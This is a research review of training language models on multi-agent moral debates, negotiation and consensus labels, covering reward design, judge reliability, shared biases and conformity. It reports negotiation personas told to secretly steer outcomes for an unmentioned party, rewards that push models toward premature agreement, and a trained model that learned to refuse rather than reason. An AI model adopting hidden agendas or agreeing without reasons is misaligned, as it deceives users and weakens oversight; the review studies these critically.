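The strongest defence of training on moral discussions is that the model may learn how to weigh reasons, which matters much more than the verdict. Samanta and colleagues say that their training teaches models to internalise deliberation as well as aggregate answers. A discussion of the promise might mention how much the friend is relying on the man, whether anyone else could help him move, and how serious the appointment is. A model that learned to look for such facts would probably give better advice even if the agents had voted the wrong way. It could also give users reasons to assess for themselves, which would answer much of the objection about moral testimony.

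Some evidence suggests that MACA teaches more than the answers in its labels. After Llama-3B trained on debates about MathQA problems, its score on CommonsenseQA rose from 53.0 to 64.6 per cent. This is more convincing than Qwen-2B's gain on the same test, because Llama-3B started well above chance. But finishing answers and formatting them correctly may again explain part of the gain, and a commonsense question with one correct option doesn't require weighing a friend's claim against a sister's.

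MACA's preference training also counts against this defence because it sorts traces by their final answers. The model might therefore learn to produce whatever reasons lead to the popular conclusion. Those reasons could be fluent and relevant, and a reader of the promise answer might not be able to tell whether they reflected real skill.

Developers could tell the difference by changing the question in ways whose effect on the answer nobody disputes, even if they don't know the right answer to the original question.

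| Test | A model that has learned the verdict | A model that has learned to weigh reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The friend releases the man from his promise | Still argues that the sister's need justifies breaking it | Points out that there is no longer a promise to break |
| The question has new names and different wording | May change its answer | Gives the same answer for the same reasons |
| The question is about a new subject, such as reporting a colleague's mistake | Finds no more of the relevant considerations than before training | Finds more of them, in the opinion of readers on both sides |
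| A user argues for the minority answer, once soundly and once with an obvious error in logic | Responds to both arguments in the same way | Takes the sound argument more seriously |

To test whether any such skill came from the consensus label, developers could train three copies of a model with DPO on the same pairs of traces. They would train the first copy to prefer the majority trace in each pair, the second to prefer the minority trace, and the third to prefer a randomly chosen one. They would then run the tests in the table on all three copies.

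If only the first copy improved, the vote must have picked out better reasoning, which would support the "normative anchor". If none of the copies improved but their verdicts changed, they learned little besides verdicts. If all three improved by about the same amount, the improvement came from training on the discussions, and the label affected only which side each model ended up on. That last result would show that moral discussions are useful training material, but it would also remove the main reason for marking the majority's answer as correct.

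## Training experiments on values and moral dilemmas

The experiments closest to training a single model on moral discussions replace the majority vote with another signal. Some use the ratings that agents give one another's answers, others use a simulated story about where an answer would lead, and the more recent ones use a judge model's verdict. The choice of signal largely determines what the trained model learns from a disagreement.

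### Peer feedback in a simulated society

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, introduced a method called Stable Alignment. They built three simulated societies, each with 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. One society ran on GPT-4 and the other two on older OpenAI models. The agents discussed 9,662 questions from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had released for training helpful and harmless models. Each discussion followed a procedure called Back-Scatter:

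1. An agent receives a question and looks up how it answered the most similar question in its memory.
2. It drafts an answer that fits the earlier one.
3. Some of the other agents rate the draft and explain their ratings.
4. The first agent revises its draft in response.
5. It stores the revised answer, which then constrains its later answers.

Separate observer agents, which have no memory, also rate the draft and the revision.

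On the promise question, an agent might first write that the man should go to the hospital. Another agent might object that this ignores the friend, and the first might add that the man should find someone else to help with the move. One agent writes each stored answer, and the agents who criticised the draft don't have to approve the revision. The answer is therefore closer to one agent's opinion after hearing comments, though Liu and colleagues write that it "reflects a group consensus rather than an individual opinion". The memory also makes an agent more consistent, whether or not its first answer was good.

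The prompt defined an answer aligned with social values as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, so the agents didn't have to work out what was right, either. Liu and colleagues call their questions controversial, but few people would disagree about how a model should respond to the example they give, which is how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

Liu and colleagues used the 169,000 training examples from the simulations to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training had three stages. In the imitation stage, the model learned from four answers to the same question, copying the highest-rated one and avoiding the other three. In the self-critique stage, it learned to write the feedback that agents gave on an answer. In the realignment stage, it received a question and a bad answer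 and learned to write both the feedback and a better answer.

The imitation and realignment stages use the loss

L = J₁ + λ Σ max(0, J₁ − Jᵢ + M(r₁ − rᵢ)).

Here J₁ is the ordinary imitation loss for the best answer and r₁ is its rating. An imitation loss is high when the model would be unlikely to write the text. The sum runs over the other three answers, M is a constant, and λ is 0.2. The penalty for a worse answer disappears only when the model is sufficiently less likely to write it than the best answer, and the required gap in loss grows with the difference in ratings. If the best answer is rated 6, the gap must be M for an answer rated 5 and 4M for an answer rated 2.

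MACA's preference pairs don't show how much better the preferred answer is. But the loss uses a single number for each answer, so an answer that all the raters found mediocre could get the same number as one that half of them admired and half condemned.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks. The first two use 200 of Anthropic's questions, and people rated the model's answers from 1 to 10. One of these two is an adversarial version that adds a bad answer after each question. The other four benchmarks measure how often the model picks the right option: the moral action in a short story (Moral Stories), a reply that respects a moral rule of thumb (MIC), a response that fits a duty (ETHICS) and a true statement instead of a common falsehood (TruthfulQA).

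| Benchmark | Alpaca | Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | Imitation stage only | All three stages | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic questions (1–10) | 5.49 | 6.31 | 6.43 | 7.35 | 7.72 |
| Adversarial version (1–10) | 2.52 | 3.49 | 6.27 | 8.23 | 8.43 |
| Moral Stories (per cent) | 40 | 47 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| MIC (per cent) | 42 | 54 | 66 | 73 | 79 |
| ETHICS (per cent) | 39 | 51 | 62 | 65 | 76 |
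| TruthfulQA (per cent) | 30 | 34 | 40 | 53 | 60 |

As in MACA, training on good and bad answers together worked better than imitating only the good ones. The large gain on the adversarial questions is less impressive than it looks, because the realignment examples, like the test questions, come with a bad answer attached. Without realignment, the model scored 6.59 instead of 8.23.

Human judges rated the trained model at least as good as ChatGPT in 66 per cent of comparisons on the ordinary questions and 69 per cent on the adversarial ones. In a separate survey, 206 people in the United States gave the trained model 5.52 out of 7 for harmlessness, compared with 5.69 for ChatGPT and 4.25 for the model that only imitated good answers. These models are now several generations old, so the comparison with ChatGPT is mostly of historical interest.

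When the simulation had only one agent, the model trained on its data still scored 7.22 on Anthropic's questions, keeping about 93 per cent of the gain over Alpaca. The remaining difference is small enough to be chance. On a test with toxic prompts, however, the single-agent data produced less than a third of the gain from the multi-agent data. Feedback from other agents may help a model handle provocation, but most of the improvement in ordinary answers seems to come from copying stronger models, as it did with MAGDi in mathematics.

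None of the six benchmarks tests how a model weighs two reasonable claims against each other. On the first two, people rated how harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful the answers were. The other four have answer keys, and for MIC, Liu and colleagues took the wrong options only from replies that severely broke a moral rule. The benchmarks therefore show that a model can learn widely accepted norms from simulated feedback, but not how it would handle the promise question. Liu and colleagues warn that their simulations probably reflect mainstream values and treat those values as fixed.

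### One model in every role

Stable Alignment needs stronger models to supply the feedback. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement with a system called MATRIX, in which one model plays everyone an answer might affect. A monopolylogue is a performance in which one actor plays all the characters.

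The model first answers the user's request. It then invents up to four roles. One is a user who carries out the answer step by step, while the others react. The same model also acts as a modulator, which rejects impossible actions, decides which roles would notice each event and comments on any harm. After at most 12 actions, the model summarises what happened, then criticises and revises its original answer. Pang and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the revised answers and on text from the simulations, so that it can answer directly.

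For the promise question, MATRIX might simulate the friend waiting beside a hired van, and the model might then revise its answer to include advice that the man call before he goes to the hospital. The roles don't vote or need to agree. The simulated consequences are still the model's own guesses. Pang and colleagues say the method activates what the model already knows about social norms instead of adding new knowledge, so it can't supply a point of view the model lacks.

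They also argue mathematically that MATRIX should do better than Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to fixed written principles. They assume that all the simulated comments together lead to a good answer at least as often as any one of them would. This assumption could fail if one role invents a harm that would never happen.

With GPT-4 as the judge, a MATRIX-trained model with 30 billion parameters beat Stable Alignment on 80 per cent of questions from the Anthropic dataset and lost on 4 per cent. In 875 human ratings, a 13-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-4. Those ratings covered responses to harmful instructions from a safety dataset, and a model can handle these well without being good at weighing one person's claim against another's.

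A comparison by Pang and colleagues bears on whether training data should include the discussion as well as its result. A model trained only on revised answers to harmful requests beat the original model in 89 per cent of comparisons when it answered directly, but in only 21 per cent when it ran the simulation before answering. The original model had won 92 per cent with the simulation. Adding answers to harmless requests to the training data raised the trained model's figure to 63 per cent, and adding the simulation text too raised it to 96 per cent. Training on conclusions alone had evidently damaged the model's ability to reason through consequences, perhaps because it had learned to refuse instead of playing the roles.

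Developers can also use agents with different attitudes without training a model afterwards. In *Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave five agents different levels of suspicion about a user's request, from assuming it was innocent to assuming it was dangerous. Each agent debated others whose level of suspicion was quite different from its own. GPT-4 generally preferred the results to those of ordinary debate. A group like this might produce more varied training data than identical agents would, but its agents disagree only about how dangerous a request is.

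### Learning to negotiate

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model directly on conflicts between values. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas. Of these, 30 per cent were about high-stakes professional decisions, 40 per cent about personal relationships and 30 per cent about everyday manners. In one, a young parent and an elderly scientist both need a hospital's only ventilator. In another, a friend of the user confesses to cheating on a partner who is also the user's friend.

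They also generated 25 pairs of opposing personas. A persona is an instruction that tells an agent what to put first, such as spending as little as possible or buying the best. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. A program picks a dilemma and a pair of personas. It gives one persona to the model in training, Qwen3-14B, and the other to a frozen copy of the same model.
2. The two agents exchange proposals for up to seven turns. To save memory, each agent sees only the last two turns.
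3. After every turn, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the agents have agreed on one concrete plan.
4. If they have, the model in training writes up the plan, and the judge scores it from 0 to 5. If they haven't agreed after seven turns, the reward is 0.
5. The program runs eight negotiations for the same dilemma and personas, then trains the model on them with GRPO.

The reward depends on the final write-up, but training adjusts how the model writes the dialogue that led to it. Anantaprayoon and colleagues chose to train the dialogue because they wanted to improve the negotiation and considered the write-up a simpler summarising task.

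Many of the personas aren't moral positions. One pair contrasts a formal business memo with a casual conversation, and another contrasts an orderly plan with a partly chaotic one. The instructions for generating the personas called for hidden agendas that an agent would put above the user's request. One persona is an instruction to secretly steer the outcome to benefit someone the user hasn't mentioned. An agreement that served this agenda would still count as a successful negotiation if the judge thought both agents had accepted it.

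### What the judge rewards

The judge scores each plan for Collective Agency, a value that Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, define as the "infinite expansion" of agency across space and time. Agency here means roughly the capacity to act meaningfully. They divide it into four aspects:

- **Knowledge** is the growth of perception and understanding.
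- **Benevolence** is a commitment to increasing other people's agency.
- **Power** is the ability to carry out one's intentions.
- **Vitality** is the ability to renew oneself, grow and endure.

They treat the four as inseparable, so a plan gets one overall score instead of four. They argue that an open-ended value lets different moral outlooks coexist better than a fixed list of rules would.

But Collective Agency is itself a moral outlook, and people could reasonably reject it. Many people would say that the point of a promise, for instance, is to limit what the person making it can do later. Someone who thinks that a good life requires restraint, or obedience to God, may not accept that more agency is always better. Using this value as the reward still requires an answer key for moral questions, in the form of a theory and a model that applies it.

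The negotiation judge's instructions narrow the value further by defining true Collective Agency as a synthesis in which "everyone wins more", rather than a compromise in which everyone loses a little. A plan can score 5 only if it weakens none of the four aspects. The description of a score of 1 includes "zero-sum framing", which means treating one side's gain as the other's loss, though that framing may be accurate when two critical patients need the only ventilator.

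The judge's scores are also a noisy measure of the standard in its instructions. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, score 100 negotiated plans with the same instructions. The two models gave the same score to only 28 plans, and the correlation between their scores was 0.24. When GPT-5.2 scored the plans twice, 91 of the 100 received the same score both times, so the instructions weren't too vague to apply consistently. In defence of the training, Anantaprayoon and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's, from 3.22 for plans GPT-4o-mini scored 3 to 3.58 for plans it scored 5. But GRPO compares individual dialogues in groups of eight, and with a correlation this low, the two models would often rank two plans differently.

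### Results of the negotiation training

During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds needed fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The model mainly learned to avoid its worst negotiations. The lowest score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest was already close to 5 by the middle of training.

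Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Qwen3-14B and with a single-agent baseline. The baseline is the same Qwen model trained with the method from their earlier paper. In that method, the model works alone, answering open-ended questions on topics such as planning a family holiday or reorganising a home office, and scores its own answers for Collective Agency. GPT-5.2 judged all the comparisons. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the results exclude pairs where its verdict changed with the order.

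| Win rate of the first model (per cent) | Resolving the conflict | Collective Agency, conflict questions | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | 57–63 | 59–62 | 52–63 |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent baseline | 68–73 | 49–51 | 38–40 |
| Single-agent baseline against original | 40–42 | 58–63 | 69 |

Each range covers text generated by always choosing the most probable next word and text generated by random sampling. The advantage over the original model is moderate, and the 57 per cent figure varied by about 10 points between runs. The advantage over the baseline is clearer.

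Training the baseline model to express a value made its answers score better on that value, even on conflict questions, but made it worse at resolving the conflicts. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that its proposals were often faithful to the value but impractical.

But on open-ended questions, which don't call for negotiation, the negotiation-trained model lost to the baseline about 60 per cent of the time. This part of the test most resembles distillation, where one model has to answer alone. On the conflict questions, the model negotiates with another agent before it answers. The experiment therefore shows that training can improve a model's negotiating, but it gives much weaker evidence that the benefit carries over when no other agent is present.

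### The therapist's dilemma

In the paper's main example, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. Reporting the confession would break confidentiality and end the therapist's career, but staying silent would leave an innocent person in prison. One agent has a persona committed to confidentiality, and the other has one committed to justice for the innocent.

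In the published dialogue, the first agent suggests looking for a way to inform the authorities without breaching confidentiality, such as an anonymous report. The second praises this and proposes that the therapist guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. The first agrees warmly, and the second adds some details. The final answer is that the therapist should guide the client to disclose the truth to the authorities, with the claim that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated" and compromises neither professional ethics nor justice.

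This is a sensible first step, and many therapists would probably try it. But the client may refuse, and then the therapist faces the choice that the question describes. Neither agent raises this possibility, and the agent responsible for justice never argues that the therapist should report the crime if persuasion fails. The agents reached agreement by assuming that the client would resolve the conflict.

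GPT-5.2, the judge, rated this answer above the original model's, which recommended an anonymous disclosure through a legal intermediary. It did so partly because the original answer overpromised by claiming to ensure exoneration and left too much to the client. But the winning answer makes the same promise and also depends on the client's cooperation. The judge's point that anonymous evidence is less likely to free a prisoner is fair, but its verdict is a poor guide to whether either answer dealt with the dilemma.

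The scoring instructions call for answers like this. An honest answer might be that the therapist should first try persuasion, and that if it fails, reasonable people disagree about whether confidentiality or the prisoner's freedom matters more. That answer leaves open that someone may lose, so it would probably get a lower score than one in which everybody wins.

### What a reward of zero teaches

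The rule that a failed negotiation earns 0 has a stronger effect than it may seem to. This version of GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

If seven of eight negotiations end in plans that score 4 and one ends in disagreement, which scores 0, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32. Each agreement then gets an advantage of +0.38, and the disagreement gets −2.65. Training makes the dialogue that ended in disagreement less likely and weights it about seven times as heavily as each of the others.

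Suppose instead that the seven plans are so bad that the judge gives each only 1. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65. The penalty for disagreement is just as large when every available agreement is bad. An agent that refused a coercive plan would face the same pressure to change as one that refused a good plan out of stubbornness.

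Under the judge's instructions, agents haven't agreed if one concedes unwillingly or if they share only vague principles. Deciding to "agree to disagree" or postponing the decision also counts as failure. On the promise question, the agents might agree on all the facts but disagree about which claims matter more. They would get a 0, however clearly they explained the difference, but could get a 4 if one of them cheerfully accepted a weak argument. Training this way encourages a model to be agreeable, a weakness that Du and colleagues had already noticed in debating models.

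The rule does have a reasonable purpose. The man can't be in two places on Saturday morning, so two advisers who never reach a recommendation aren't much help to him. Many failed negotiations probably had no moral content worth preserving. The pair that set order against chaos had the lowest rate of agreement, 82.5 per cent. Such agents may fail simply because nobody can satisfy both instructions.

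The zero reward for disagreement may also have had a limited effect on this model. Only about 3 per cent of the training dialogues ended in disagreement, with an average advantage of −1.69. About 72 per cent taught the model to prefer some agreements to others, and the remaining quarter had no effect because all eight rewards in the group were equal. That quarter includes any dilemma on which all eight negotiations failed, so the rule has no effect where disagreement is most persistent. Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't train a model without the zero reward, so nobody knows how much of the rise in agreement it caused.

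They acknowledge that they ran no experiments to separate the effects of the personas, the dilemmas, the negotiation and the training method. They also did no human evaluation, and they caution that faster agreement may mean "premature compromise". Their own baseline supports this caution. It reached agreement in about 1.7 rounds, compared with 2.1 for the original model, but resolved conflicts worse, so neither agreement nor its speed is a good sign of quality.

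A prompt can also produce agreement without any change to a model's weights. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had three agents debate as stakeholders in a dilemma and then vote on a proposal that a moderator had written to address all their requests. On one set of dilemmas, a prompt that made the agents list the people affected, the consequences and the uncertainties turned what Cooper and Velásquez call a "6% debate standoff" into full consensus in 95 per cent of cases. If a different prompt can move the rate of agreement this far, the rate is weak evidence that the agents have found the right answer.

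A fairer reward could score a failed negotiation on how accurately its final text states what the agents agree on and what they still disagree on. Developers could train one model with this reward and another with the zero reward, then ask people on both sides of each dilemma which model's answers better represent their position.

### Rewarding arguments instead of agreement

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 by rewarding good arguments instead of agreement. The model writes eight separate arguments about a dilemma and then judges them against one another. This involves no discussion, but the experiment is still relevant because it tests whether a model trained to reason well about moral questions also makes better moral judgments.

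A larger model extracted 185 conflicts from four classic works of literature and wrote each in formal logic as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. To exclude the kind of escape that the therapist's dilemma allowed, a program then checked that P is compatible with either duty alone but not with both. This left 156 dilemmas. The therapist's dilemma could pass this test if P included the client's refusal to confess, because no plan would then both keep the secret and free the prisoner. The check is only as good as the translation into logic, but *Learning to Negotiate* had no comparable check.

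The model argued each dilemma from five ethical positions, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty, which gave 780 prompts. It wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to produce the arguments with the most support in these comparisons, with a penalty for length. Because all eight arguments for a prompt take the same ethical position, the reward doesn't directly favour one moral theory over another.

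De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on three sets of questions that it hadn't trained on.

| Measure (per cent) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the assumptions in the user's account | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

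The model became more consistent and more direct, but its judgement didn't improve. The third measure uses everyday conflicts told from each side. Both before and after training, the model agreed with both narrators nearly half the time. For example, it would tell the man that he was right to go to the hospital and tell the friend that the man had let him down. On the fables, the only questions in the table with an agreed answer, accuracy fell by 3.1 points, a small but probably real drop.

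Training also made the model less consistent at comparing arguments. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it failed to reach a consistent preference on 33.5 per cent of pairs before training and 47.3 per cent afterwards. When it did reach one, it agreed with people about as often as before. The model's own verdicts on dilemmas had become steadier, but if training had taught it to weigh reasons, one would expect its comparisons of arguments to become steadier too.

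These results come from one small model. They matter for consensus training because it is tempting to measure consistency when there is no answer key. In mathematics, where answers can be checked, Samanta and colleagues showed that self-consistency went with accuracy. On these moral questions, one kind of consistency improved while the available measures of good judgement stayed the same or got worse. That consistency was also easy to obtain, since the original model reversed its verdict in only 2.1 per cent of cases after seeing four worked examples in its prompt. Those examples also made it much less likely to side with both narrators, but far more likely to accept the user's assumptions.

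### Training towards several answers

Reinforcement learning can move a model towards quite different moral views. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO to train models towards a named ethical theory and tested them on new kinds of decision. The training worked for both utilitarianism and duty-based ethics, which often conflict. It produced no improvement for virtue ethics, probably because of the model's initial bias. Since training can succeed with conflicting theories, success shows that the model has adopted the target theory but is no reason to think the theory is right.

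Some researchers have tried to avoid a single target altogether. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) distinguishes three aims:

- **Overton pluralism** means that a model presents the full range of reasonable answers to a question.
- **Steerable pluralism** means that it can answer from a particular outlook when a user asks for one.
- **Distributional pluralism** means that its answers vary in the same proportions as those of a chosen population.

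For the promise question, the first kind of model would explain the case for both going to the hospital and helping the friend. The second would give whichever case the user asked for. The third would recommend the hospital in 60 per cent of its answers if 60 per cent of the population held that view. A consensus label fits none of the three, but the discussion that produced it could supply material for the first.

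*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to give several perspectives in one answer without a special prompt. It uses GRPO, as MACA and *Learning to Negotiate* do, but rewards answers for covering more of the reference perspectives and for not repeating them. In its experiments, small models trained this way did better than much larger ones and a system that combines several models. This suggests that a model answering alone can still give more than one view.

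Training could also reward the considerations in an answer instead of its conclusion. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) describes MoReBench, in which experts write detailed criteria for each moral scenario, such as the trade-offs a good answer should discuss. Answers with different conclusions can all score well. On the promise question, agents 1 and 3 could both earn a high reward if each took the other side's claim seriously. However, experts need time to write the criteria, so this approach loses much of the labor saving that makes debate among models attractive.

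Both approaches still need someone to decide which perspectives or considerations belong on the list. The perspectives in the Overton experiment come from a dataset generated by a ChatGPT model. Human annotators from varied backgrounds checked the dataset, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* acknowledges that it may still favor the values of majority groups. A model trained on such a list can learn to present every view on it and still omit views that the ChatGPT model never generated.

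## How shared biases enter the consensus and the trained model

A vote can only choose among the answers that the agents give. If all the agents share a bias, voting can't correct it, and adding agents makes the wrong label more likely, as the shared-error calculation showed. How much this matters in practice depends on how alike real models are, how discussion affects the biases they share, and what a model learns from the resulting labels. Researchers have measured the first two quite directly, but most evidence about the third comes from training that involved no consensus.

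### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

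When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models agreed in 60 per cent of such cases on average, compared with the third expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, 349 models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Closely related models agreed far more often, with two versions of Llama, one of which can also read images, reaching 97 per cent. Debates usually use copies of a single model, which are even more closely related.

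Models from the same developer shared more errors than other pairs, but only by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. On HELM, accuracy made a bigger difference than sharing a developer. By Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different developers would agree on 60 per cent of their joint mistakes, and on about 74 per cent if each model were one standard deviation more accurate. More accurate agents make fewer mistakes, but voting is less likely to correct those that remain.

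Some of this agreement may have little to do with how the models were made. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so people and models both choose them more often. If the answer key contains a mistake, two accurate models that both give the right answer will be scored as sharing an error, which could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy.

The measure also says nothing about yes-or-no questions, where two wrong agents always agree. There, the important thing is how often they are wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers both cases:

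κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. If each model answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

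Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On both test sets, the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

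### Biases in moral judgement

Researchers can test whether a model's answer to a contested moral question depends on something that should make no difference, even though they can't count mistakes on such a question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), they gave the models and 285 people in the United States the same 22 dilemmas, 13 of them moral dilemmas and the rest conflicts between self-interest and the common good.

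In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing (omission bias) more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant taking the opposite course. Both biases also appeared in a second set of reworded dilemmas and in everyday conflicts from Reddit.

Omission bias could affect the advice given to a doctor who is deciding whether to tell her patient about a diagnosis today. Three copies of a model might all advise waiting because it requires no action, and their unanimous label would look like considered agreement.

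The final experiment tested where the biases came from. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but the version without chatbot training did not, and neither did a third version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier concludes that efforts to make the model behave as its developer and users wanted had introduced the biases. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that models from three companies had the same biases because the companies trained different starting models towards a similar idea of a good chatbot.

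The lean towards "no" covers several different biases. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect on other kinds of question. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could alter a model's moral choices. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a "no" combines a word, a position on the page and a rejection of what the question proposes, and that a model could be drawn to any of the three.

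To separate them, Huang independently varied the wording, order and labels of 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. Each pull is measured from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no effect. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total lean of −0.91 towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21, and the model had almost no preference for rejecting proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without extended reasoning, looked nearly neutral on the ordinary yes-or-no test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

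Every model had at least one such bias, but the biases differed between models. In a mixed group, biases in opposite directions can partly cancel out, while copies of one model all lean the same way. Suppose a model has no real preference about the man who promised to help his friend move house, but answers "no" 70 per cent of the time to any question about him. Asked whether he should break the promise, it recommends breaking it with probability 0.3. Asked whether he should keep it, it recommends breaking it with probability 0.7. Huang measures the bias as the difference between these, here −0.4. With a majority vote of three independent answers, the probabilities become 0.216 and 0.784, and the bias grows to about −0.57. Training on the consensus labels would mostly teach the model to answer "no" to both questions, and so to give contradictory recommendations.

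### Conformity during the discussion

Agents often give up an answer without hearing a better argument, so discussion may not reduce their shared biases. Du and colleagues reported an early sign of this when they described their agents as "agreeable". In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested for this with teams of ten copies of a model, using three versions of a three-round procedure. In the first, each agent read the other nine answers before revising its own. In the second, it revised its answer without seeing any others. In the third, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, to show whether a longer prompt alone changed the result.

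The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with awkward numbers, and on difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a knowledge test.

| Final round (per cent) | Accuracy, revising alone | Accuracy, debate | Agreement, revising alone | Agreement, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, arithmetic | 61.0 | 58.8 | 73.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama-8B, arithmetic | 41.0 | 39.3 | 46.5 | 67.6 |
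| Ministral-8B, arithmetic | 48.3 | 20.7 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen-7B, multiple choice | 66.7 | 60.7 | 81.7 | 90.1 |
| Llama-8B, multiple choice | 47.7 | 45.0 | 64.0 | 79.6 |
| Ministral-8B, multiple choice | 65.3 | 62.0 | 84.1 | 83.5 |

Debate produced lower scores than revising alone in all six cases, though the two differences for Llama could easily be due to chance. In four cases, debate also made the agents agree more. A developer without an answer key would see only the agreement, and would probably conclude that the debates with Qwen and Llama were the better source of labels. On arithmetic, Qwen gave more correct answers after reading about unrelated problems (63.2 per cent) than after reading the other agents' work on the same problem.

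Agents' final answers matched the most common answer from the previous round in up to 85.5 per cent of cases. This figure may include agents that already held the common answer, in which case it overstates conformity. On arithmetic problems, Ministral agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading the others' answers. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer to 53.0 per cent of these problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7 per cent.

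Bertalanič and Fortuna call this difference of 32.3 points the oracle gap, because a perfect judge could have picked the right answer from the agents' answers. The gap means less on multiple-choice questions, where a correct minority answer may be luck. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94 per cent of the time.

Groups of three wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. When Qwen agents read only two of the other answers, as they would in a group of three, they matched the common answer on arithmetic 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent when they read nine. Using stronger agents may not prevent it either. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and others, 2025), in which debate lowered accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. But all these experiments used unguided debate, and Srivastava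 and colleagues roughly halved the rate of unreasoned switches to wrong answers by changing the prompt.

On some moral dilemmas, discussion moves groups in a consistent direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to rate how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good, both alone and after six rounds of discussion in pairs or threes. Groups of every model rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, as more acceptable than the model did alone, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly. Human groups shift the same way, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences, whereas the models seemed to give less weight to moral norms or to become more impartial between strangers and people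 they knew. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) found no such consistent direction when different models judged 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. GPT-4.1 moved more than 70 per cent of the verdicts towards "not at fault" when it spoke first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spoke third, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

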